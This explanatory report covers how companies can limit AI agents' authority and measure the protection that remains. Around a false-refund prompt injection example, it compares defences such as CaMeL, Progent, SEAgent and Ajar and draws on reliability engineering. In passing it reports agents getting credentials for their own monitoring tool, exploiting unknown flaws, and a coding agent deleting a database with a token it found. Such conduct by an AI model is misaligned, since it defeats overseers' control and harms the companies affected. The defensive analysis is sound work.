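| Untrusted input | Look up orders and pay refunds that clerks request | Clerks have to read the customers' emails |
| Sensitive access | Answer general questions about products and delivery | The assistant cannot look up an order |
| Changes and outside messages | Prepare a refund and a reply | A clerk has to check and send both |

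Another option is to use two agents, one that reads email and one that pays refunds. This works only if the email agent can pass very little to the paying agent. If it can send free text, it may pass on the stranger's instructions, as happened when one ServiceNow agent called a more powerful one. A form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list leaves much less room for instructions. If the paying agent is also limited to paying the account already on record, the worst a stranger can do is obtain an undeserved refund for a real customer, who could be the stranger.

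Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session if the switch blocks a path of attack. For example, an agent could browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files.

The Rule of Two reduces the damage from prompt injection but does nothing about ordinary mistakes. An assistant that follows it could still refund the wrong customer named Jansen. Meta also warns that a user may confirm an action without thinking. This is a serious weakness for a company that lets its agent keep all three properties and relies on human approval, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

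### Putting the rules outside the model

A company can also let the agent propose any action and have ordinary software apply rules to decide whether to carry it out. Progent is a language for writing these rules. Each rule specifies which tool calls to allow, under what conditions, and what to do if a call does not qualify. For example, the wholesaler could allow a refund only if it does not exceed the price of the order and the bank account has been on record for at least 30 days. The false refund email cannot change the account's age, however persuasive it is. Customers who have recently changed banks would have to wait for a clerk.

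Progent can have a language model write these rules for each task, which saves work and helps when tasks vary, but also brings back a common cause of failure. If the model misinterprets the task, it may write a rule that permits the mistake. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent can tighten its rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them, which limits this risk. In tests, Progent has greatly reduced successful attacks but has not eliminated them.

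Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system whose rules an agent cannot override. People first label each tool and database with details such as whether its contents come from unchecked outside sources and how much harm its actions could do. As the agent works, SEAgent records where information flows and checks this path before each tool call. One rule blocks any change of moderate or high sensitivity that follows from unchecked outside text.

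In AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. They also never succeeded in a second set of attacks. The costs were mostly small:

| Cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | None with one or two tools, 5.1% with three or more |
| Time to check the rules | 3 to 6 thousandths of a second |
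| Correct tool calls with SEAgent's memory component | 68.3%, compared with 73.0% without protection |
| Time for a one-tool task with the memory component | 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.8 |

SEAgent's memory component decides what the agent can recall from earlier requests. Its overhead mattered less in longer conversations, where SEAgent used about a third less text than the unprotected system. IsolateGPT, an older design that runs each tool in its own compartment, did much worse in the same study. On tasks with two tools, 37% of its tool calls were correct, compared with 79% for an unprotected agent, and it took about three times as long.

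These results are of little use for judging the wholesaler's case, because Ji and colleagues measured attacks and wrongly blocked tasks on different sets of tasks. A refund requested by email starts with outside text and ends with a payment, which SEAgent's rule forbids. The assistant could never pay such a refund without an exception, but if the exception covered all refunds, the rule would no longer stop the false refund.

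SEAgent's labels are another weakness. Both wrongly blocked tasks involved information from Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unchecked. They suggest labelling it as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then reach the agent by editing a page. Every new tool needs labels too. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so a forgotten rule causes no visible problem until someone exploits the gap.

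*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them and a trusted step has authorised their use. For example, the wholesaler's assistant would not see the payment tool until a clerk had confirmed the bank details by telephone. In tests with seven models, injected instructions led to a high-risk action in 25% of trials under a filter that ignored risk, and in none under the proposed design. Every model still completed the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool, but the models processed about 17% more text on average.

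All seven models had the same 25% failure rate because the older filter exposed the dangerous tool too early in a quarter of the tasks. The experiment therefore tests the filters and reveals little about the models. Iyer and Suresh Babu also found that the protection fails if outside text can forge the authorisation, so a customer's email claiming that the bank details are confirmed must not count as confirmation. This design also does not prevent the assistant from paying the wrong amount once the payment tool is visible.

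### Lending authority for a limited time

Elastic least privilege, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, grants an agent temporary authority and revokes it automatically. Nobody has tested the complete design, and the paper's example is a simulation with invented settings. The table applies those settings to the wholesaler.

| Part | Purpose | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Authority that the agent always has | Read the support mailbox |
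| Envelope | The most it can borrow unless its owner changes the policy | Read customer records, pay refunds and send replies |
| Ceiling | Combinations that it may never have in one session | Untrusted text, private data and the ability to change or send something |
| Lease | A time limit on each loan | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for making changes |
| Budget | A limit on borrowing over time | Up to 600 units, refilled at 5 units a minute |

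Each loan costs units for every minute the agent keeps it. Reading has a weight of 1, making changes 3 and administration 9. The cost rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

Cost per minute = (sum of the weights) × 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

An agent with one of the three forbidden properties pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The ceiling prevents an agent from gaining the third at any price. Repeated requests also raise the price, so an agent cannot get a lot of access at a low price by requesting it in small pieces.

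In the simulation, a coding agent has to repair a program. It borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for six more to fix it, and returns both. This costs 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would cost 240. The agent can see the prices in advance, so it has a reason to choose the cheaper plan. Real agents may not respond this way. When Parkinson and other researchers labelled tools by their power, the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful ones.

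The simulation also includes an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The ceiling prevents publication. The properties stay with the session after the agent returns its access, because the private code is still in its context. The budget runs out after the agent borrows access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each. The owner receives a single request for 22 repositories during a task that needed none of them, which is much easier to judge than 22 separate requests.

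Eleven minutes is long enough to copy a repository, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm. The size of each loan also matters. If the wholesaler treated its whole customer database as one loan, reading it would use about 3 units a minute while the budget refilled at 5, so the assistant could renew the loan every hour and never run out. Separate loans for each customer's record would work better but require more administration.

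The ceiling would stop genuine refunds as well as the false one, because once the assistant has read a stranger's email and a customer's record, it cannot pay anyone in that session without an exception from its owner. Parkinson and colleagues suggest passing a cleaned-up request to a separate session, much like the form between two agents.

Elastic least privilege removes permanent access as a common cause of failure, but the software that grants temporary access remains one. That software must control every route to the company's systems, because a forgotten key inside a tool would bypass the budget and the ceiling. The company also has to choose the settings. If the budget is too small, the assistant cannot do its job, and an attacker can use it up to stop legitimate work.

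### Making damage reversible

The previous designs are mostly meant to prevent harmful actions. Backups and delays limit the harm after one happens, whatever its cause, as Railway's off-site copy did for PocketOS.

The wholesaler could hold each refund for a day before the money leaves, keep deleted records for a month and store backups in an account that the assistant cannot reach. It could also limit the total that the assistant can pay each day. The largest possible loss from false refunds is then:

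Largest loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

With a daily limit of €2,000, the company could lose €8,000 if it noticed the problem after four days, but €88,000 if it took 44 days, as Meta did with its support assistant. Delaying refunds also helps only if someone checks them while they wait. These measures make customers wait a day and require the company to use some storage, and employees need to practise restoring a backup before they depend on it.

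Nobody can reverse the theft of a customer list. When misuse of an authority would be irreversible in this way, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the authority either be above the ceiling or require approval every time it is used.

Logs also have to be outside the agent's control. The payment system and other tools should write the entries themselves, to a place where the assistant can't change or delete them. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes linked records that reveal tampering, and a way to immediately withdraw access from everything that received it through an agent. Each entry should also identify the email or request that led to the payment, but this creates another copy of customers' data that the company has to protect.

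A stop control should end the agent's process and revoke its tokens. A message asking the agent to stop is not enough, because the agent may misread or ignore it. The control also needs its own credentials. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the tool that was monitoring them, and an agent with similar access to a stop control might be able to disable it. Stopping an agent can leave a task such as a refund half done, just as an outage can, so employees need a record of unfinished tasks.

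### Which design would stop the false refund?

| Design | Result for the false refund | Common cause that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | It succeeds unless a rule or a person catches the new bank details | Deception of the agent |
| CaMeL | It fails if a clerk's request sets the plan and only accounts already on record can receive money | False values in the email |
| Rule of Two | It fails if the assistant gives up one property, or if a supervisor notices | Careless approval |
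| Rules outside the model | It fails if a rule covers recent changes to bank details | Missing rules and wrong labels |
| Elastic least privilege | It fails, as do genuine refunds without an exception | Access that does not pass through the lender |
| Delayed payment | It succeeds, but the company can cancel it within a day | Nobody checks in time |

Several of these designs depend on the same human decision about what to trust. If an employee marks incoming email as trusted, CaMeL, SEAgent and the elastic ceiling can all fail at once, so using all three adds less protection than it appears to. A fixed rule about new bank details and a one-day delay overlap less, because the rule depends on the age of the account and the delay depends on someone checking. A company with 80 employees could also afford both, and neither requires a research prototype.

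### What official guidance asks for

The most important official document is the guidance that six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 1 May 2026. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) says it is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, which includes a company like the wholesaler. The guidance also covers risks from the systems an agent connects to, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*.

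The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Until standards and testing methods mature, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish, a technology vendor). This advice supports backups and delays even where they slow an agent down.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also suggests considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. An ordinary web form, on which signed-in customers select an order, might handle most of the wholesaler's refunds without any language model reading a stranger's text.

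NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. According to Hartman, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 that lists existing standards it might apply to agents' identities. They include OAuth, which Drift used, and zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Hartman says his broker uses the same standards, and he has made that point in a comment to NIST, so he is not a neutral source.

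OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language model applications. It divides the problem into too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval, all of which apply to the wholesaler's assistant.

### Nadella's comparison with insiders

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should manage AI models as they manage powerful employees (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that a model can be an insider risk without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He concluded that companies should assume from the start that a model may be compromised, and "separate the supply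 of intelligence from the authority over it".

Nadella set out seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it copes when parts of it break or someone attacks it.
- Each company should set its own limits on a model's access and actions.
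- Auditors should not have to trust a model's own account of its behaviour.
- An authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.
- Companies should promptly tell the people affected when a system fails.

Comparing AI agents to insiders is useful because companies already know how to limit what a trusted person can do. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get the right to sign for a company's money. How capable an agent is and what it should be allowed to do are separate questions, but many companies settle both with one click when they install it.

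Some familiar controls work less well on agents than on employees. Employees know they could lose their jobs, whereas an agent, as Parkinson and colleagues note, has no fear of an audit. A company can also run hundreds of copies of one agent, and the same deceptive email may work on all of them. An agent may also mistake text in a stranger's message for an order from its manager, which a clerk would not normally do. Controls that physically prevent an action therefore carry over better to agents than those that rely on deterrence or good sense.

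The principle about using more than one model is the least convincing of the seven, since models from different companies share many errors. Nadella's requirement that models show their reasoning has limits, as he acknowledges, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells Agent 365, a product for controlling agents from any supplier. That is a reason to examine the product carefully, but most of the principles apply equally to controls that a company builds itself or buys elsewhere.

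### Which demands are binding?

None of these documents is binding in itself. The six agencies offer advice, NIST's paper is a proposal, OWASP's list is voluntary and Nadella's principles are one executive's opinion. The technical proposals have even less standing. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) is an individual's draft that expires on 30 September 2026, and Sweeney's proposal is also a draft. Such drafts are valid for at most six months and, according to the notice in *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on how agents prove their identity, should be cited only as "work in progress".

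A company can bind a supplier to any of these demands by contract. The wholesaler could, for instance, require the maker of its assistant to report incidents within 48 hours and provide logs that the assistant cannot change.

Older laws apply whether or not an agent is involved. The OCC fined Capital One for failing to assess its risks properly, without relying on a technology-specific rule, and DORA requires EU financial firms to manage the risks of their technology suppliers. If the wholesaler is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to protect customers' personal data with security appropriate to the risk. The regulation does not mention credential brokers or the Rule of Two, but after a breach, a company that had given its assistant permanent access to every customer record might struggle to convince a regulator that this was appropriate, particularly when six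 national cyber agencies had publicly advised against broad access.

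## How can the remaining margin be measured?

Several published measures each cover part of the protection that would remain if an agent failed, but no single number covers all of it. Each measure needs different data. The attack success rate, the usual result of a security test, gives little information about that remaining protection.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

The chance that an attack causes harm is the product of two probabilities:

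P(harm) = P(agent fails) × P(other layers fail, given that the agent has failed)

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack deceives the assistant multiplied by the probability that the other controls then fail to stop it. The remaining margin depends only on the second probability. Suppose two companies each pay 1 false refund for every 1,000 fraudulent emails. At the first, the assistant accepts 1 email in 20, and the payment rules let 1 in 50 of those through. At the second, the assistant accepts only 1 in 1,000, but the payment rules stop none of those, so the company has no remaining margin. If an attacker finds a new wording that deceives either assistant half the time, the first company will pay a false refund for 1 email in 100 and the second for 1 in 2.

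A more resistant model makes the system safer, but it also makes attack tests less likely to reveal faults in the layers behind it. If the assistant ignores an injected instruction, it never requests the payment, so the payment rules have nothing to block. Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler tests its system with 500 false refund emails, and the assistant follows the instructions in 1 in 100. Only about five requests reach the payment rules. If the rules block all five, the attack success rate is zero, but rules that miss one false request in five would also block all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). If the assistant followed the instructions in only 1 in 1,000 emails, the rules would probably receive no requests during the test.

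Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, ran into this problem with AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that other researchers used to evaluate SEAgent. The AgentDojo attack they considered fails against their agent even without a defence, so a success rate of zero with a defence would have shown nothing about the defence. This can happen because models improve after a benchmark is released, while its attacks stay the same.

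The attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes both describe only what happened during the test. They do not cover actions that a defence would have allowed but the agent never attempted. Attack success rates are still useful for choosing a model, since they show how often the other layers will have to stop an attack.

### Reach

Reach is an agent's authority written out as a list. Parkinson and colleagues define it as a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource, such as "change customer 512's bank details". The set includes whatever the agent can cause indirectly.

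*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a related term, blast radius, as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is necessary. By this definition, if a manager had to approve every refund above €500, the assistant's blast radius would still include refunds up to that amount but not larger ones.

To measure reach, a company needs a complete list of the agent's credentials, the permissions each one grants, and the files, network connections and other services the agent can use. A list of the tools named in its instructions is not enough, because it would leave out credentials like the token that PocketOS's coding agent found on the user's computer and used to delete the database.

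Permissions can be hard to interpret. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of AI agents that investigate cloud security, describes how access to a resource can come from a role, from a policy attached to the resource itself or from a wildcard. An administrator who wants to know who can read a file has to trace all of these to the people and programs that can use them.

A plain count of what an agent can reach treats a public price list and a customer database alike. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a score between 0 and 1:

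Score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope reflects how many people and systems misuse would affect. In the paper's examples, an entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14 and a confidential document shared by a team scores 0.40. The designers chose the weights rather than measuring them, and a weighted sum can hide an extreme value. For example, if the assistant can permanently destroy the only record of one customer's order, with a scope of 0.1, an irreversibility of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the score is 0.46. That is only slightly higher than the shared document's score, even though the team could restore the document from an earlier version.

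Reach does not depend on how the model behaves, so it sets an outer limit on the harm if the agent fails completely. It does not measure how likely that failure is, or how many other layers would have to fail before the agent could access a particular resource.

### Permission gap

To calculate the permission gap, a company needs a list of the permissions it has granted an agent and a log of the ones the agent uses. Revoking the unused permissions limits what the agent can access.

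There can be no margin left even when the gap between granted and used permissions is zero. The wholesaler's assistant changes customer records and pays refunds every day, so both permissions count as used. The attack in the false refund email requires only those two permissions. If it succeeds, the log will show both in use, which makes them look more necessary.

The gap also depends on the period over which the company measures it. Suppose the assistant has 12 permissions and uses all of them in a month. Its monthly gap is zero, but a single refund needs only three permissions, so the other nine are available to a stranger who deceives the assistant during a refund. The company therefore has to measure least privilege for agents task by task.

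### Ajar: what a defence would allow

Ajar, the tool built by Sharma and colleagues, measures unneeded authority by testing the defence, meaning any layer that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. For each task, Ajar generates calls that the task needs and calls that it does not, and records which ones the defence would allow. The agent's model takes no part in the test, so Ajar can reveal an unneeded permission even if the agent would not use it.

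The unneeded calls differ in how much harm they could do, and Sharma and colleagues give them weights accordingly:

| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| A reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a file or writing a draft | 1 |
| A reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
| An irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| An irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

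The main score is over-privilege leakage, the harm-weighted share of unneeded calls that the defence allows:

Leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed / total weight of all unneeded calls

Suppose a task has four unneeded calls, one of each weight. A defence that allows the first and third has a leakage of (1 + 9) / (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 10/40 = 0.25. A defence that allows only the fourth has a leakage of 27/40, or about 0.68. The second defence would rank better by a simple count, because it allows one unneeded call instead of two.

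A defence that blocks everything would score well on leakage alone, so Sharma and colleagues also report sufficiency, the share of needed calls that the defence allows. They applied Ajar to the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, workplace messages, travel and office work. This produced 10,471 tests, of which 9,039 involved unneeded calls.

Four of the defences they measured are access-control systems. Progent and CaMeL are two of the designs that could restore separate layers. AC4A uses a language model to write an access policy for each task, and Permission Assistant uses one to predict whether the user would permit a call. With no record of a user's past decisions, the four systems had leakage between 0.08 and 0.13, depending partly on which model made the decisions. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5, the more capable of the two models, alongside two simple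 reference points.

| Defence or reference point | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 72% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 0.355 | 100% | – | – |
| Exact list of allowed calls | 0.002 | 91% | – | – |

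The list of allowed tools permits any use of a tool that the task needs, including a payment to the wrong account. All four defences are much tighter than this list. The exact list also fixes the details of each call, such as the account and the amount. Even the tightest of the four defences leaks about 40 times as much as the exact list. Researchers can write an exact list because they already know the correct solution to each task, which a company normally does not. The exact list is useful mainly as evidence that leakage can be low without reducing useful work.

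Leakage is a poor guide to how much legitimate work a defence prevents. Progent and AC4A differ by less than 0.009 in leakage, but Progent, which leaks slightly less, completes 37 percentage points more of the tasks. A company that compared only leakage could treat the two as equivalent and choose the one that completes far fewer tasks. CaMeL's low leakage comes partly from blocking legitimate work, including about 41% of the calls that the tasks needed or were entitled to make.

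Claude Code's auto mode, the AI check that Anthropic made the default for many customers, had a leakage of 0.30 and reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 points. Its score comes from a smaller set of calls, so the comparison with the other defences is not exact, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling. Permission Assistant's leakage fell to 0.02 when it had a record of past decisions. The researchers built that record from the same kind of labels they used for scoring, so a real user's record would probably help less.

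Another result in Ajar comes closer to measuring the remaining margin. The researchers could test the four defences on 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo. A defence admits an attack if it would allow every call that the attack needs. The four defences each admitted between 16 and 46 of the attacks, or roughly 3% to 8%, while the list of allowed tools admitted 99. When a defence admits an attack, the model's refusal is the only protection left, even though an ordinary test might record no successful attack.

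The scores are given to three decimal places, but they are not that precise. When the researchers repeated their tests, the defences made the same decision only 91% to 98% of the time. AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 over three identical runs, and the margins of error of all four access-control defences overlap. The results are precise enough to distinguish these four defences from a plain list of tools, but not to rank them.

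Leakage can also be counted in two valid ways, which measure slightly different things. Progent, which narrows its rules as a task proceeds, has a leakage of 0.103 if each call counts once, but 0.034 if a call counts again at every point where the agent could make it.

Ajar also depends on judgements about what a task needs. AgentDojo's own scoring confirms 27% of the labels, and the other 73% depend on the researchers' rules. Some calls are borderline, such as a harmless search that a careful employee might make before acting. The harm weights are also judgements, but the defences ranked in largely the same order under five other sets of weights.

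To use Ajar on its own assistant, the wholesaler would need a set of typical tasks with a correct solution for each. Writing these would be manageable for refunds but much harder for an assistant that answers whatever 80 employees ask.

### Security distance: counting unknown flaws

Ajar measures one layer at a time. Another measure, k-zero-day safety, covers the whole route from an attacker to an asset. A zero-day flaw is a weakness that the defenders do not know about and so cannot repair. Since nobody can say which unknown flaws exist, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, count how many an attacker would need:

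k = the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws on any route to the asset

Known flaws add nothing to the count, because an attacker can already use them. The same flaw on two computers counts once.

In the first example, an attacker on the internet wants to control a computer behind a firewall. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary scan finds nothing wrong. But two computers run the same remote login program, and under the default settings one unknown flaw in that program would let the attacker through both, so k is 1. If the administrator restricts who may connect to the program on the outer computer, every route requires two different flaws and k rises to 2, although the scan result stays the same.

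Sensible precautions do not always increase k. In one of the paper's networks, three web servers run the same software. Running a different program on each would not help, because the attacker needs to get past only one of them. In another network, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to reach an important server, so k is 2. Adding a backup server leaves k at 2 in one location, raises it to 3 in another, and lowers it to 1 in a third, where the main server has to accept connections from the backup, which creates a shorter route.

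The assistant has a large effect on k at the wholesaler. Suppose that before the company installed it, an outsider needed one unknown flaw to get inside the network and a different one to enter any particular system, so every asset had a k of 2. Wang and colleagues allow the calculation to start from an insider attack or a user's mistake. A deceived assistant can be treated the same way, with the attacker starting with the assistant's authority.

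| Asset | k before the assistant | k if a stranger deceives the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list | 2 | 0 |
| Money for a false refund | 2 | 0 |
| Backups in an account the assistant cannot use | 2 | 1 |

The backups' distance is halved because the attacker is now inside the network, even though the assistant has no permission to open them. The company could argue that a successful deception is an unknown flaw and add 1 to each number in the last column. That seems too generous, because it is well known that language models can follow instructions in a stranger's text, and only the wording that will work is unknown.

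Wang and colleagues warn against taking such assumptions too far. If an analyst assumes an insider on every computer, k is zero everywhere and the calculation is useless. Assuming that one specific assistant has failed is more informative, because it shows which assets are still protected by another safeguard.

To calculate k for a real network, a company needs to know the network's computers and connections, the services that outsiders or other machines can reach, and the privileges of each service. It also has to judge which programs might share a flaw. Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. Checking whether k reaches a small fixed number, such as 3, is much easier and would often be enough. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original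 method also assumes a complete map of the possible attacks.

The count treats all unknown flaws as equally likely, although some programs have had far more scrutiny than others. Wang and colleagues had not tested the measure on real attacks, which they blame on a lack of suitable data. A higher k also does not guarantee safety against a capable attacker, since Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged industrial equipment, used four zero-day flaws. A k of 2 may provide less protection now than it did in 2013, because OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws during their intrusion into Hugging Face.

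The calculation of k leaves out people. A rule that two clerks must handle each refund doesn't increase k, because neither clerk is a software flaw. AuthorityLens counts the participants needed to bring about an outcome, which captures this kind of protection but doesn't measure flaws in software. The wholesaler would need both numbers to describe the protection it had before it introduced the assistant.

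### Dependence: the beta factor and joint failures

Under k-zero-day safety, two flaws count as either the same or different. For layers that share only some of their failures, reliability engineers use the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with other components. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit it to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

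They give a formula for a pair of identical safety devices, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. Their faults are hidden until someone tests them:

P ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × τ)² / 3 + β × λ × τ / 2

P is the average probability that neither device works when needed, λ (lambda) is the rate at which one device fails, and τ (tau) is the time between tests. As in the formula for the finance department's layers, one term covers separate failures and the other covers failures from a common cause.

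Suppose each device develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and engineers test the pair once a year, so that λ × τ = 0.02.

| β | Chance that both have failed when needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, from expert judgement or with a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and staff training. It gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic that makes decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Changing β from 1% to 10% changes the result in the table almost fivefold, so a few overly favourable answers could make a company's system look much safer than it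 is.

The beta factor also assumes that a common cause defeats every device in the group. A fault that disables two devices out of three does not fit. Engineers who have enough data count joint failures by size instead, using alpha factors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define them as:

α_k = failure events that disabled exactly k devices / all failure events in the group

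For example, a group of three pumps might have 100 failure events on record. If 90 events disabled one pump, 8 disabled two pumps and 2 disabled all three, α₂ is 0.08 and α₃ is 0.02. In this notation, k is the number of failed devices, not the number of unknown flaws.

The estimate also depends on the cause of failure. For one class of nuclear plant equipment, Ma and colleagues estimate α₂ at about 1.1% across all causes but 3.5% for environmental causes, such as heat or debris. An average across all causes can therefore hide the kind of failure that the layers are most likely to share.

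Counting joint failures requires years of records, including failures that did no harm because another device worked. US nuclear plants have such records, but they are becoming less useful as failures become rarer. The average number of common-cause failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the lack of data to make estimation harder.

A company with an AI agent would need to know how often one layer failed and another stopped the harm. Published incident reports mostly leave out those cases, and someone who counted only disasters would conclude that layers always fail together. Tests can fill part of the gap, and researchers have already measured how often AI reviewers make the same errors, but the results apply only to the tasks and models tested.

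Some of an agent's dependencies might be better modelled explicitly than estimated, even from good data. Ma and colleagues distinguish between redundant devices that fail from the same cause and a digital controller whose failure disables several devices it operates. They recommend modelling the controller's connections explicitly, because engineers already know that the devices depend on it. The wholesaler's assistant is more like the controller. It signs in, requests the refund and pays it, so the company already knows without a statistical estimate that those steps depend on the same agent. A beta factor is more suitable for what the assistant does not control, such as two reviewers who might both accept the same false invoice.

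Analysts may also miss common causes if they look only for similar components. The NRC describes a common-cause group as components that are likely to fail for the same reason and are usually similar, for example in manufacturer or maintenance. A login, a payment limit and a log are very different, so this search could miss the credential that controls all three.

Another NRC practice carries over more easily. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the agency's analysts raise the estimated chance that the same problem affects the redundant ones. According to the NRC, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's risk. A company that discovers a forgotten key in one of its agent's tools could assume that the other tools are more likely to contain one.

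### Time: detection and revocation

Any measure of protection should also include time, because a layer that has failed silently provides no protection until somebody finds the fault. According to the formula for the pair of safety devices, with a β of 10%, testing them every six months instead of every year reduces the chance that both have failed from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,900.

For an agent, two intervals determine how long a failure can continue:

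Time exposed = time to detect the failure + time to revoke the access

A company needs three timestamps to measure the remaining margin: when the misuse began, when somebody recognised it and when the last credential stopped working. The first often comes from an investigation long afterwards, as with the 44 days at Meta. The last may be later than it appears because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, a system may keep a stored copy of a token and requests already under way can finish after an administrator revokes access. They argue that anyone who builds their design for temporary authority would have to measure this delay.

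Parkinson and colleagues propose combining time and reach in a measure called authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the length of a task. An agent that returns its access early therefore has a lower score. *CreepScope* (2026) measures only the authority an agent can still use after the legitimate need for it has ended. It checks this throughout the task and again at the end, whether or not an attack takes place. At the wholesaler, such a measure would show that the assistant can still open a customer's record long after it has paid the refund.

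Average detection times can be misleading. Suppose a company has ten incidents, notices nine of them within an hour and takes 44 days to notice the tenth. The median is at most an hour, but the mean is more than four days, and most of the harm may come from the tenth incident. Averages also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, so a company with poor monitoring can report a better average than one that also finds incidents that are hard to detect.

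Even a short exposure time is little comfort where the harm is immediate, as it was at PocketOS.

### Adapting attackers, rare events and whole organisations

An attacker needs only one useful action that the defence allows, and can keep looking for it, so a leakage of 0.10 does not mean that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance. Ajar draws the details of its test calls from the simulated company's data, the correct solutions and the benchmark's existing attacks, so the test may not cover an account number that an attacker invents. If a company adjusts its defence until it handles every listed call correctly, its score will improve more than its security.

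The reliability measures can also underestimate how often layers will fail together, because they rely on past joint failures and attackers look for whatever the layers share. k-zero-day safety is less prone to this problem because it is based on the attacker's shortest route, but it covers only the routes on the map.

Rare failures are also hard to measure because they require so many tests. The finance department in the opening example believed that false payments would get past its three layers 1 time in 8,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, it would need about 24,000 independent tests with no failures. At one test a day, this would take 66 years, and the company would have to leave the agent and every other layer unchanged throughout.

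Analysts may leave the worst event out of their model. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was much greater than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis, according to Sakharov, and CERN had to revise its protection. Physicists underestimated the worst case even though they understood helium far better than anyone yet understands how AI agents behave.

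None of these measures covers an entire organisation. Reach describes an agent, leakage describes a defence and k describes the route to an asset. They leave out the accounts clerk who phones a customer about new bank details, so they would not change if she stopped phoning because she trusted the assistant. They also leave out effects on other companies. Each of Drift's customers could have measured its own exposure correctly without learning that one theft would affect hundreds of others.

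Sakharov argues that safety cannot generally be reduced to separate limits on a few quantities, because procedures, human actions and a system's history matter too. For example, measuring how quickly OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert of 27 June would not have shown that the people who received it would let the test continue.
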